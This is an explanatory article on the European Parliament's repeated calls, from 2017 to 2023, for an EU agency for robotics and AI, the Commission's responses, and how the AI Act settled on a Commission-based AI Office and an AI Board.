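# The European Parliament's call for a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, and what became of it

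## What Parliament asked for in 2017 and what such a request can achieve

The European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence is a proposed public body that the European Union (EU) has never created. The European Parliament, the EU's directly elected chamber, officially took up the idea in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The resolution asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider creating an agency of technical, ethical and regulatory experts to help public authorities keep up with developments in robotics. Most of the attention went to its sections on liability for damage that robots cause and on "electronic persons".

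In 2024 the EU passed a general law on AI, the AI Act. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, help to apply it. Parliament asked for rather less in 2017 than some of its members claimed on the day of the request, and this affects whether the two bodies amount to what it wanted.

### Why Parliament had to ask

Under the EU treaties, only the European Commission can propose laws, with few exceptions. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national government ministers, can amend, pass or reject these proposals, but even an idea with a large majority in Parliament normally cannot become law until the Commission proposes it.

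Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Parliament may ask the Commission to propose a law on any matter where it thinks the EU needs one. The Commission may decline, but it must give its reasons. In a 2010 agreement with Parliament, the Commission also agreed to report within three months on what it would do about each request. Parliament can therefore use a request to force an answer and make a refusal awkward, but not to force a law.

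The treaty requires a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those who vote, to approve such a request. Parliament had 751 seats in 2017, so approval needed at least 376 votes.

### What an EU agency is, and what it may decide

An EU agency, such as the European Medicines Agency, is a body set up under EU law, separate from the Commission, with its own legal personality, management, staff and budget. Legal personality lets the agency sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A Commission department has no legal personality of its own. Its staff work for the Commission, and its head answers to a commissioner. Parliament and the Council normally set up an agency by regulation, on a proposal from the Commission, and a management board that includes the member states oversees the agency's director.

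EU case law limits the powers that lawmakers can give an agency, starting with *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about a scrap metal fund. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let outside bodies run the fund, and an Italian steel company objected to the charges. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the outside body makes policy. Lawyers have applied the rule to EU agencies ever since.

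The Court returned to the question in 2014, in a case the United Kingdom had brought against the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) power to ban short selling in an emergency. Short selling is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The Court upheld the power because the lawmakers had spelled out the conditions for using it and courts could review each decision. It also accepted Article 114 of the treaty, which covers the EU's internal market, as a legal basis. After that judgment, an agency could clearly take binding decisions against private firms, as long as the legislation defined the power precisely enough.

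### From a working group to a vote

The request came from Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), which deals with civil and commercial law, company law and intellectual property. JURI took up robotics because it also handles ethical questions about new technologies. According to the explanatory statement in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), JURI set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015. The group included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees, and it consulted experts from very different backgrounds. Its main aim was to draft civil law rules, and the proposal for an agency was an addition to that work.

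Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote. She presented her draft in May 2016. Six other committees could send JURI an opinion, and Parltrack, an online database of Parliament's files, lists 926 amendments for the whole procedure. One amendment to a draft opinion called for "a robotics agency" to coordinate the legislative work of the EU institutions and the member states. This would have been a more political job than giving expert advice, and Parliament's final text includes nothing similar.

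The opinions show little demand for a new body. The transport committee did not mention an agency, which is a little odd because transport is the only sector Parliament later named when it explained what the agency was for. The civil liberties committee thought that an existing panel that advises the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, could eventually help define ethical guidelines and standards for robots and AI.

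JURI approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* dates the vote to 12 January 2017. The full Parliament voted five weeks later.

Accounts of that second vote disagree. A press report, Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, put it at 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. Parliament's own online summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, has 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats those figures. The official minutes settle the matter. In their Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), both results appear, attached to different votes:

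| What members voted on | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole resolution | 396 | 123 | 85 |
| One word, "strictly", in a recital on who can be strictly liable for a robot's acts | 451 | 138 | 20 |
| The second half of paragraph 2, on an agency to run a register of robots | 412 | 202 | 14 |

The press reported the final vote correctly, with 396 in favour. Whoever wrote the summary presumably copied 451 from the vote on "strictly", two rows above the final vote in the results table. The error matters because the request needed 376 votes, and it passed by 20 rather than 75.

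The last row of the table gives the only recorded vote on the passage about the agency itself. ALDE, the liberal group, voted 58 to 4 against it. The 58 included Jean-Marie Cavada, who followed the file for the group in JURI, and Kaja Kallas and Dita Charanzová, who had drafted the opinions of the industry and internal market committees. Nearly all of the conservative ECR group also voted against, as did most of the far right and much of the left. The majority in favour came from the Christian Democrats of the EPP, the Socialists and the Greens. Ten EPP members broke ranks, including Henna Virkkunen, who in 2024 became the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy.

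ALDE also demanded separate votes on the heading "A European Agency", on paragraphs 16, 17 and 67, and on the mention of the agency in the annex. Parliament kept all of these passages, but its minutes have no figures for the votes. That day, members also rejected a recital on a possible tax on robots' work, by 302 votes to 288, and a call for a debate on a basic income, by 328 to 286. Delvaux tweeted afterwards that she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right", Agence Europe reported.

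### Nine things on the list

The passages on the agency are short. In paragraph 16 Parliament gave its purpose, in paragraph 17 its tasks and resources, and in paragraph 2 and the annex a possible extra job, the register. Paragraph 67 is a single sentence on cost. Taken apart, they yield nine items against which one can check any later body:

1. **Expertise.** Give authorities in the EU institutions and the member states the technical, ethical and regulatory knowledge they need to respond in time, above all to cross-border developments.
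2. **Monitoring.** Follow robotics applications across sectors and disciplines.
3. **Standards.** Identify standards for best practice.
4. **Rules and principles.** Recommend regulatory measures where appropriate, and define new principles.
5. **Consumer protection.** Address potential problems for consumers, along with what Parliament called "systematic challenges" (it probably meant systemic ones).
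6. **A yearly report.** Tell Parliament every year about the latest developments in robotics and any action they call for.
7. **A register, possibly.** Run an EU-wide register of advanced robots.
8. **A budget.** Have a "proper budget" of its own.
9. **A mixed staff.** Employ regulators together with outside technical and ethical experts.

Some of these requests are weaker than they look. On standards, Parliament wanted the agency only to identify good practice. Elsewhere in the resolution, it left the work on technical standards to the Commission and the European and international standards organisations. Parliament asked the Commission for the yearly report, and the agency only "if created", so the Commission could have met that request alone. Parliament only asked the Commission to investigate whether an agency should run the register. The Commission would also have set the criteria for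 which robots had to be registered.

Parliament asked for an expert adviser that would monitor the field and perhaps keep a register. It did not ask for enforcement powers, so the agency could not have fined a company, inspected a factory, approved a product or taken one off the market. The *Meroni* limit hardly affects the 2017 request, because advice and monitoring involve no binding decisions, and keeping a register under criteria set by somebody else is about as narrow a power as an agency can hold. The case law would matter for a more ambitious design, such as an agency free to decide which AI systems are too dangerous to sell.

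The list is also about robots. Although the agency's name includes "Artificial Intelligence", in paragraph 17 Parliament wrote of "robotics-based applications" and developments in robotics. In paragraph 1 it wanted a definition of smart robots that included "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body. On a literal reading, the agency would have had little to do with software that runs on a server and answers questions, which is most of what people now mean by AI. That reading is probably too strict, since Parliament wrote of "robotics and AI" together throughout the resolution. Still, comparing the request with a present-day regulator of large language models goes some way beyond the wording of the 2017 text.

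### How soft the request was

In paragraph 65, the European Parliament formally requested, "on the basis of Article 225", a proposal for a directive on civil law rules on robotics. Under this treaty procedure, the Commission must give reasons if it does not submit a proposal. Parliament did not use the procedure for the agency; in paragraph 16 it only asked the Commission "to consider the designation" of one.

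Parliament's formal request for a directive barely mentions the agency. Parliament wanted the directive to follow the recommendations in the annex, and the annex mentions the agency once, in the passage on the register, which an agency could manage "in case such an Agency is created". Everything else on the list of nine, from expertise to staffing, is outside those recommendations. A directive would also have been an unusual way to create an agency, because it sets a result for member states to achieve through national law, whereas lawmakers set up agencies by regulation. Even if the Commission had accepted the formal request in full, it would have needed a second proposal to create the agency.

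Parliament hedged in the other passages too. It wrote "if created" in paragraph 17, and noted in paragraph 67 that the proposal would cost money "if a new European agency is set up". In the explanatory statement, Delvaux described the creation of an agency as something the resolution "suggested". The Greens/EFA group slightly overstated the request in its press release on the day of the vote, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, when it announced that Parliament had "called for the creation of a European Agency".

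Most of Parliament still seems to have wanted an agency. It gave the agency its own heading, described its staff, and declared that the problems and potential of robotics "justify" a proper budget for it. A majority of members kept these passages when the liberals put them to separate votes. But Parliament chose words that left the decision to the Commission, which could consider the idea, drop it, and still have done what paragraph 16 asked.

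"Designation" is also ambiguous, because designating a body means naming the one that will do a job, and that body may already exist. The verb is common in EU laws that tell governments to pick a national authority. So the Commission could have read paragraph 16 as a request to create a new agency or to give the work to an existing one. The EU had done the latter in 2012, when it handed its observatory on counterfeiting and piracy to the agency that registers EU trade marks. In 2017 the obvious candidates were the EU's agency for network and information security and its aviation safety agency, which was already dealing with drones. In paragraph 67, Parliament expected a cost if a *new* agency was set up, which suggests that it had also considered using an existing one.

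The idea that the Commission could have designated one of its own departments is much harder to reconcile with the resolution. Parliament addressed its request for a yearly report to "the Commission (and the European Agency, if created)", as two separate bodies. It wanted the agency to have a budget and its own kind of staff, and it used the word "agency", which in EU law means a body outside the Commission. Parliament was flexible about whether the agency had to be new, but nothing in the resolution suggests that it would have counted a Commission department as one.

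## How the Commission answered, and the case for and against an agency

The Commission turned down the agency in May 2017 and offered an advisory body instead. Over the next four years it found other ways to do several of the tasks Parliament had listed for the agency, but it never proposed a separate body with its own staff and budget.

### The reply of May 2017

The Commission's first public comments were noncommittal. In February 2017, one of its representatives told a seminar in Parliament that the JURI report was well timed and its questions important. The speech appeared online as the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017).

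The plenary debate, transcribed in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), took place on 15 February, the day before the vote. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, stood in for Věra Jourová. He answered the request for liability rules in five points and did not mention the agency. He said the measures Parliament proposed would need "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis" before the Commission could draw conclusions. Jan Philipp Albrecht, speaking for the Greens, was a little surprised at how reserved the Commission was. But Delvaux did not mention the agency in her opening or closing speech either, so Moedas was under no great pressure to bring it up.

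The formal reply, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, came on 16 May, the last day of the three-month limit. According to a summary by Covington & Burling lawyers in the National Law Review, the Commission did not consider an agency necessary and proposed a high-level advisory body on robotics. *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Commission's description of a body "which could provide knowledge and expertise to the Commission".

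The agency is the only request in the lawyers' summary that the Commission refused outright. It left other points open. For example, it would analyse whether the EU needed common definitions of smart robots, and it was already evaluating its directives on defective products and on machinery.

Neither the lawyers nor Stahl and colleagues report why the Commission refused. It did not have to give a reason, because the agency was not part of the Article 225 request. People have since offered many reasons for not having an agency, some of them good, but there is no basis for attributing them to the Commission of 2017.

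The Commission's alternative was also narrower, because it offered to obtain expertise for itself, whereas Parliament wanted expertise for public authorities in the EU institutions and the member states.

### What the Commission set up or proposed instead

The advisory body took about a year to appear. In March 2018 the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group on AI, which would draft ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness, safety and transparency. Digital Watch's *European Commission forms experts groups on AI and liability and new technologies* reports that the Commission also planned a second group, on liability and new technologies. That subject was central to Parliament's formal request.

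By July the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members. According to the law firm Cooley (2018), they included machine learning academics, a professor of philosophy and ethics, a director of engineering and computer programmers. They were similar to the technical and ethical experts Parliament had wanted an agency to employ, but the group did not employ its members. The register entry, EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, classes the group as "informal" and "temporary" and puts it under DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy. The group published its ethics guidelines and policy recommendations in 2019 and finished its work in 2020.

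In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out ideas for legislation. It now wanted national authorities to cooperate in a European framework. According to Stahl and colleagues, the authorities would exchange information and best practice, identify emerging trends, and advise on standards and certification. They could also issue guidance and opinions. The model was data protection law, under which national authorities enforce the rules and meet in a European board. The Commission wanted close links with existing authorities in each sector, to "complement existing expertise". This was the closest it came in these years to arguing publicly against a new central body, though it was making a case for working with existing authorities and did not directly oppose an agency.

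Parliament adopted another resolution in October 2020. According to Parltrack, it asked for coordination by the Commission "and/or" any EU bodies and agencies that might be designated for the purpose. Under that wording, the Commission could meet Parliament's request by coordinating the work itself. In practice, the Commission responded with the draft AI Act of April 2021, which included a European Artificial Intelligence Board.

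Under the draft, the Board would advise and assist the Commission. It would collect and share expertise among the member states, help them apply the law consistently, and issue opinions on questions such as technical standards and guidance on fines. Its members would be the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. The Commission would chair the meetings, prepare the agenda and provide administrative support. Stahl and colleagues put the expected staff at five full-time posts.

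| Arrangement | Main job | Who did it, or would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on AI (2018) | Ethics guidelines and policy recommendations | 52 outside experts, under DG Connect |
| Expert group on liability and new technologies (2018) | Advice on who pays for damage | Experts chosen by the Commission |
| AI Watch | Following developments in AI | The Commission |
| Cooperation framework (White Paper, 2020) | Exchanging information, spotting trends, advising on standards | National and sector authorities |
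| AI Board (draft AI Act, 2021) | Advising the Commission, helping countries apply the law consistently | National authorities, with the Commission in the chair |

Together, these arrangements did or would have done much of what Parliament had listed in 2017, including monitoring and drafting principles. None had legal personality or its own budget.

### The objections

Four members mentioned the agency in the 2017 debate, and three of them were against it. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, told Parliament to reject "a new EU agency". She gave no separate argument for this, but she criticised the report in general for mixing science fiction with real problems, and said legislators should deal with the robots that exist.

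Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian who spoke for the conservative ECR group, called the initiative premature and feared that citizens in every member state would end up paying for the agency and for a new robot insurance scheme. He also thought the report ignored the technological gap between central and peripheral member states. João Pimenta Lopes, a Portuguese member of the left group, disliked the idea of yet another agency that would limit each country's ability to develop according to its own interests.

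Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Socialist, was the only supporter. He said an agency could give public authorities a clear view of the opportunities and challenges, and that he would like it to be in Romania.

Probably the best objection to a new agency is that it would duplicate the work of existing regulators, but nobody in the debate made it. Robots and AI systems are used in cars, hospitals, banks and factories, which already have regulators. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords argued that existing bodies can and do cover many of the new problems, according to a review of the debate by Stahl and colleagues. The review also found that most EU countries that had acted on AI in a particular sector had used the existing regulator, mainly in finance and competition. In 2020 Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal, tried to replace a call for a new agency with "the idea of entrusting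 an existing European" body, according to Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

Stahl and colleagues, who favour an agency, also worry that the industry might capture it, and that it would come to serve the companies it was supposed to watch. They add that it might extend its own remit and burden small firms, or give the public false assurance that an AI system is fair.

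### How well the objections hold up

Several of these objections apply to a regulator, but Parliament had asked for an adviser, which could have done little to over-regulate a market and would not have taken any decision away from the Portuguese or Bulgarian government. Pimenta Lopes had a point if he expected the advice to lead to EU-wide rules, as it might well have. But that would be an objection to the rules, which the EU could write without an agency and later did.

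The cost objection is hard to judge because nobody had estimated what the agency would cost. Dzhambazki also treated two proposals as one, since the insurance scheme did not depend on the agency. The European Medicines Agency would be a poor guide to the cost of a body that monitors a field and writes reports, though even a small agency needs a director, a management board and a building.

The objection that it is too early to regulate is arguably a reason to create an agency, because lawmakers most need somebody to explain a technology when they do not yet understand it well enough to regulate it in detail. Michał Boni, a Polish Christian Democrat, took roughly this position in the debate. He said it was not the time for strong regulation, but he also wanted it to be possible to register all AI and have it monitored.

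The objection about duplication is more serious, but AI expertise is scarce and each sector regulator needs only some of it. Stahl and colleagues' main argument for a new body is that overseeing AI takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge together, so it helps to have it all in one place. A medical device authority in a small country may struggle to hire even one good machine learning specialist. A central team could give that authority, and the regulators for cars and machinery, the expertise they need without taking over their powers.

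The register is an example of a job that no sector regulator would do alone. Stahl and colleagues note in their summary of the 2017 proposal that manufacturers may keep records of the autonomous systems they have sold, but these records are not public. A common register would make safety warnings and recalls easier, much as identification numbers do for cars.

The other good argument for an agency is that it would be independent of the Commission. The Commission conceded that it needed outside expertise when it recruited 52 experts, so after 2018 the disagreement was mostly about whom the experts should work for. Parliament and the national governments also have to decide on AI laws, and an expert group that advises the Commission is of limited use to them, especially when they want to know whether a Commission proposal is any good. France and other countries also called for an EU-level regulator.

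None of this quite shows that the EU needed a new agency, because an existing one with an extra department could have pooled the expertise and stayed separate from the Commission, for less money. The duplication argument therefore counts against a new body, but it does little to support the Commission's choice of a temporary group inside its own structure.

### Designs for an agency

Stahl and colleagues found that Parliament had described its agency in too little detail for them to assess whether it was feasible. They had tried to supply the detail themselves through SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI. SHERPA published a short version of its plan, *A European Agency for AI*, in November 2020, five months before the draft AI Act. The 2022 article grew out of the same project, so the two publications amount to one proposal.

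The agency in this plan would be larger than the one Parliament had described, though still mostly advisory. It would have legal personality and 13 functions. Among other things it would:

- recommend changes in the law to Parliament, the Council and the Commission;
- identify "red lines" that AI should not cross;
- set benchmarks for enforcement;
- run an alert system that warns authorities of risks to life and health;
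- develop common criteria for assessing and certifying AI systems.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission would all appoint members of the management board, but the Commission would have no vote on it. The agency would have a scientific committee, an advisory committee with seats for industry and civil society, and a network connecting it to national authorities and other EU agencies. SHERPA also wanted guaranteed funding, and a review by Parliament every five years that could end in a proposal to abolish the agency. It urged the EU to start quickly, with a pilot if necessary.

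When the Commission published its plan for the Board, Stahl and colleagues compared the Board's tasks with their own list of 13 functions. They found that six were fully covered, five were partly or possibly covered, and only two, the benchmarks and the alert system, were missing. This count is generous, because they treat the Board's power under the draft to give opinions on "matters related to the implementation of this Regulation" as covering recommendations to Parliament for new legislation. They also count general guidance on legal questions as covered, but a few paragraphs later they recommend expanding the Board's remit to include it.

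Their criticism of the Board's structure is stronger. They thought the Board was too close to the Commission, which would chair it and receive most of its advice. The Board could invite scientists, companies and civil society, but they would have no permanent seats. They recommended an independent Board that also served Parliament and the Council, with standing committees on ethics, science and human rights.

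Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the work of the Commission's expert group, took a more abstract approach in *Foundations for the Future* (2021). She distinguished four roles for an AI institution: coordinating others' policies, analysing where the gaps are, developing new measures, and investigating whether people keep to the rules. She used these roles to sketch different versions of a European AI agency. In her terms, Parliament had asked in 2017 for an agency that would do analysis and also develop some principles. SHERPA added a good deal of coordination. Neither wanted the agency to do much investigation, which is the role people usually have in mind when they call for an AI regulator.

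### What the consultation can show

SHERPA tested its plan on experts during 2020. Thirteen members of the project's stakeholder board discussed a first draft online in March. Five experts formed a focus group in June, and nine people filled in a questionnaire for it. In August and September the researchers interviewed ten more, including policymakers, legal advisers and people from industry and civil society.

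One respondent to the consultation questionnaire warned that the agency could become too bureaucratic and should stay small. Another wanted to put it inside an existing EU institution. A third thought a new regulator "undesirable given the fuzzyness of the target", since three years earlier everybody had worried about big data and now it was AI. The implied prediction that concern about AI would also pass now looks wrong, but the objection is still a fair warning about setting up an agency around a fashionable word.

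The consultation cannot show that the agency would work. The groups were small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. The ten interviewees commented on a draft that already assumed an agency. Their comments could help improve the draft, but this was a poor way to find out whether a network of national authorities would do the job better. Even if all of them had liked the plan, that would only be evidence of its reputation among specialists.

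Stahl and colleagues call their design one possible proposal among many, and they wanted the Commission to carry out a full impact assessment to find out which gaps an agency would fill. They also leave open how to judge whether the agency had achieved its purpose. A useful start would be to count how often national authorities have had to judge an AI product without anyone on staff who understood it, and to compare the cost of hiring such experts in every country with the cost of sharing them.

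## Parliament's later attempts to get an AI body, 2019 to 2026

After the Commission's refusal in 2017, Parliament raised the idea of an AI body again in 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023. The role it had in mind changed from advising on robots in 2017 to regulating algorithms in 2019 and, from 2020, helping to apply a general law on AI.

### A regulator for algorithms

In 2019 the idea came from the industry committee, not from JURI. Ashley Fox, a British Conservative, drafted the committee's report on industrial policy for AI and robotics, in which the committee asked the Commission and the member states to consider creating "a European regulatory agency for AI and algorithmic decision-making".

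The call survived the plenary vote of 12 February 2019 intact. In the adopted text, European Parliament (2019), the agency has six tasks:

- classify algorithms and their uses by how much harm they could do to citizens;
- investigate algorithmic systems that may infringe human rights, for instance after a tip from a whistle-blower;
- advise other regulators on the algorithms in their fields;
- give people who do not know the legal procedures a contact point, so that they can claim damages;
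- check companies' impact assessments, and approve or reject the use of algorithms in sensitive areas such as private health care;
- investigate suspected violations of rights, both in single decisions and in statistical patterns such as discrimination.

The committee's version had the same six, as its summary in the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* shows. The Parliament's summary of the adopted text gives only four, but the plenary had not cut the other two. Members adopted the resolution by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions.

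This agency would have been far more powerful than the one Parliament had described two years earlier, because it could have stopped a hospital company from using an algorithm. Under the short-selling judgment of 2014, such a power needs a law that spells out when to use it. There was no AI law, and Parliament had not worked out which law would set those conditions. In the same resolution, it advised caution about making a comprehensive AI law, since rules for each sector might work better.

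As in its first request, Parliament asked only for somebody to "consider" an agency and did not use Article 225. Parltrack lists a Commission reply, SP(2019)327, but no proposal for an agency followed.

### The agency in the 2020 draft

JURI took the idea up again in 2020, in a report on the ethics of AI. The rapporteur, the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco, wanted Parliament to use Article 225 to request a regulation on ethical principles, and attached a full draft. One can reconstruct what he wrote about the agency from other members' amendments to delete it, such as those in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

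García del Blanco gave the "European Agency for Artificial Intelligence" a section of its own. He recalled the 2017 resolution, leaving "Robotics" out of the agency's name, and called on the Commission to follow up on it. In a recital he wrote that Parliament "continues to call for the establishment" of an agency, which is rather stronger than what it had said in 2017. The agency would have five tasks:

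1. supervise the application of the new regulation;
2. issue guidance on it;
3. liaise with the national supervisory authorities and coordinate their work;
4. develop a European certificate of ethical compliance;
5. support regular exchanges with stakeholders and civil society.

This list omits the agency's main purpose in 2017, which was to provide expertise to public authorities. It also omits monitoring new technology and reporting to Parliament every year. In 2017 there was no AI law to supervise, so Parliament asked for experts on robots. By 2020 it was asking for a law, with an authority in every member state to enforce it, and García del Blanco wanted a body to coordinate the authorities, of which there could be up to 27.

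He also put the agency in the annex, among the detailed recommendations for the law, whereas in 2017 nearly everything about the agency had been outside the formal request. If Parliament had adopted the 2020 draft unchanged, the Commission would have had to explain why it did not want an agency.

### How the agency disappeared

JURI discussed the draft on 12 May 2020. According to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*, four groups questioned the agency: the Christian Democrats of the EPP, the liberals of Renew Europe, the conservative ECR and the far-right ID. Together they held about three-fifths of Parliament's seats.

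The liberals and most of the right had already opposed the agency's register in 2017. The EPP had supported it, and without the EPP an agency no longer had a majority.

García del Blanco said he was willing to revise his draft, but not for accounting reasons. He told his colleagues that if Parliament gave up the agency, it should "only be because there is no added value". This was a reasonable test, but he could not make the other groups apply it.

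Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, tabled amendments to delete the heading on the agency, the paragraphs asking for it, its list of tasks and the recital supporting it. He explained briefly in a new recital that the goal was "to avoid creation of another one agency" and that the EU should instead have strict rules for cooperation between member states. He also wanted to state that the proposal would cost nothing. These points do not show that an agency would have lacked added value.

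The liberals were more flexible. In Parltrack's *128 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2020/2012(INL)*, the Danish member proposed that the Commission explore giving the work to "a new or an existing EU body". Her examples were ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS); and the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

JURI's compromise is in European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the version that went to the plenary:

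| Subject | García del Blanco's draft | JURI's final report |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence | "the Commission and/or any relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" that may be designated (paragraph 128) |
| Choice of body | A new agency, on a detailed proposal from the Commission | The Commission finds "the most appropriate solution"; ENISA, the EDPS and the Ombudsman are examples of existing bodies (paragraph 128) |
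| Expertise | Not among the agency's five tasks | A centre of expertise for academia, research, industry and individual experts (paragraph 130) |
| Ethics certificate | The agency develops the criteria and the application process | The same work, as part of coordination at EU level (paragraph 135) |
| Place in the system | National authorities supervise, and the agency coordinates them | National authorities supervise, and the Commission and/or designated bodies coordinate them (paragraph 145) |
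| Cost | Extra cost if the EU sets up a new agency | Extra cost if a European body receives the means to coordinate (paragraph 149) |

The final text neither asked for a new agency nor ruled one out. Voss had wanted the Commission to find "an appropriate solution" for a common approach, and those words are in a recital of the final report. Melchior's three examples are also there, but her "new or existing" body was changed to an existing one.

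Some of the edits did little more than replace one term with another. García del Blanco had written that "such a body" would benefit industry and make citizens more aware of the risks and opportunities. The final report makes the same claim about "such coordination". The claim is less convincing without the body, because coordination is unlikely to raise citizens' awareness if no particular organisation is responsible for it.

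The tasks also became vaguer. The annex now listed eleven for the Commission and any designated bodies, each beginning with "cooperating". Supervising the application of the regulation, for example, became "cooperating in monitoring the implementation". Two of the eleven, both about raising awareness, were nearly identical.

The centre of expertise is the part of the final report closest to the 2017 request. It would have brought together outside specialists and involved consumer organisations. But Parliament only suggested it, and did not say who would run or fund it, or whether it would have staff. Parliament now treated expertise and coordination as separate tasks, though the same agency could have done both, and did not firmly assign either one.

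Parliament adopted the report on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). The majority was far larger than in 2017, when the request for civil law rules passed with 20 more votes than it needed. Dropping the agency presumably helped, but the two resolutions differed in too many other ways to say how much.

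### The added value study and the liability report

García del Blanco had asked for a debate about added value, but Parliament's research service did not publish its added value study until September, four months after the argument in JURI. *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020) argued that common EU legislation could boost the internal market and give the EU a strategic advantage. This supports the case for common rules but does not settle who should oversee them, since replacing 27 laws with one could bring those benefits whether an agency, a board or the Commission was in charge.

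Voss was meanwhile drafting JURI's report on liability for damage caused by AI. His draft gave a standing committee of national experts and stakeholders, rather than an agency, the job of helping the Commission amend a list of high-risk systems. After the autumn compromises, the Commission was still responsible for updating the list, Agence Europe reported. The committee would not have been a substitute for the agency, because a standing committee meets when the Commission needs it and has no staff of its own.

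### "A costly new EU Agency"

Parliament also had a temporary special committee on AI, with Voss as its rapporteur. In his draft of November 2021 he called for an "adequately resourced mechanism" to supervise the application of AI laws, and preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". The Commission had already proposed such a board in its draft AI Act.

The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), which contains the replies, shows little agreement, even within the political groups. García del Blanco and four other Socialists answered the cost argument by calling an agency the most cost-effective option, because applying AI laws takes expertise from several disciplines. Their agency would also review incident reports every year, look for emerging trends, and help small firms. Eva Kaili, a Greek Socialist, and four colleagues tabled the six tasks of 2019 again. Their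 version refers to a procedure "we proposed for the public sector", which makes no sense in a parliamentary resolution, so somebody probably pasted the list from an expert's report.

Most of the other amendments concerned the preference for a board. The Greens wanted to delete it. The Left kept it, including the word "costly". A group of liberals wanted Parliament to "strongly" prefer a board, while another liberal amendment removed the preference. Andrus Ansip and Stéphane Séjourné signed both. Henna Virkkunen, who had voted against the agency's register in 2017, joined Voss in an amendment that kept the preference and added business, research and civil society groups to the board without voting rights.

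In the governance section of its final report, European Parliament (2022), the committee neither asked for an agency nor said it preferred a board. It called for "consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement" of AI laws and praised forums in which companies and other stakeholders take part.

By contrast, Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee* says that the text the committee adopted on 22 March 2022 still favoured a board over an expensive agency. That matches Voss's November 2021 draft but not the governance section of the final report, so the journalist was probably working from the draft. The plenary adopted the report on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022).

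### An agency in everything but name

With the draft AI Act, Parliament could write an AI body into the legislation itself, provided that the Council agreed. Until then, it could only ask the Commission to propose one.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work. Both had signed amendments to remove the special committee's preference for a board, but their draft report of April 2022 (European Parliament, 2022) kept the AI Board and gave it more tasks so that countries would apply the law in the same way.

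Parliament went further in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It replaced the Board with a European Artificial Intelligence Office, an independent EU body with legal personality, its own secretariat and a seat in Brussels. The Office would be accountable to Parliament and the Council. It would have:

- a management board, in which each national supervisory authority had one vote, and the Commission, the EDPS, ENISA and the EU's fundamental rights agency had seats but no votes;
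- an executive director in charge of the secretariat;
- an advisory forum for companies, civil society and academics.

This was an EU agency by any normal definition, but Parliament had stopped using the word, which is understandable after the earlier reference to a "costly new EU Agency". Its structure also resembles SHERPA's 2020 plan, which likewise gave the Commission no vote on the board.

The Office would advise national authorities, share expertise among them, mediate their disagreements, coordinate joint investigations of cross-border cases, and give opinions and guidance on the law. Parliament added several tasks on what it called foundation models, roughly the general-purpose AI models of the final act. The Office would monitor these models, hold regular talks with their developers, keep track of very large training runs, and publish a yearly report on the state of the field with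 policy options. Parliament very likely added these tasks because of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, seven months after Benifei and Tudorache's draft.

The Office would have been independent but would have had little power over companies. National authorities would still have investigated them and imposed the fines. In this respect the proposal was closer to Parliament's 2017 request than to the regulator proposed in 2019. The yearly report and the sharing of expertise also resembled tasks listed in the 2017 request, although robots had almost disappeared from the proposal.

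### What the negotiations left

The Council had adopted its position in December 2022 and wanted to keep a board of member state representatives. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023, in negotiations that included the Commission. The deal kept the AI Board and provided for an AI Office within the Commission, instead of the independent body that Parliament had proposed under the same name.

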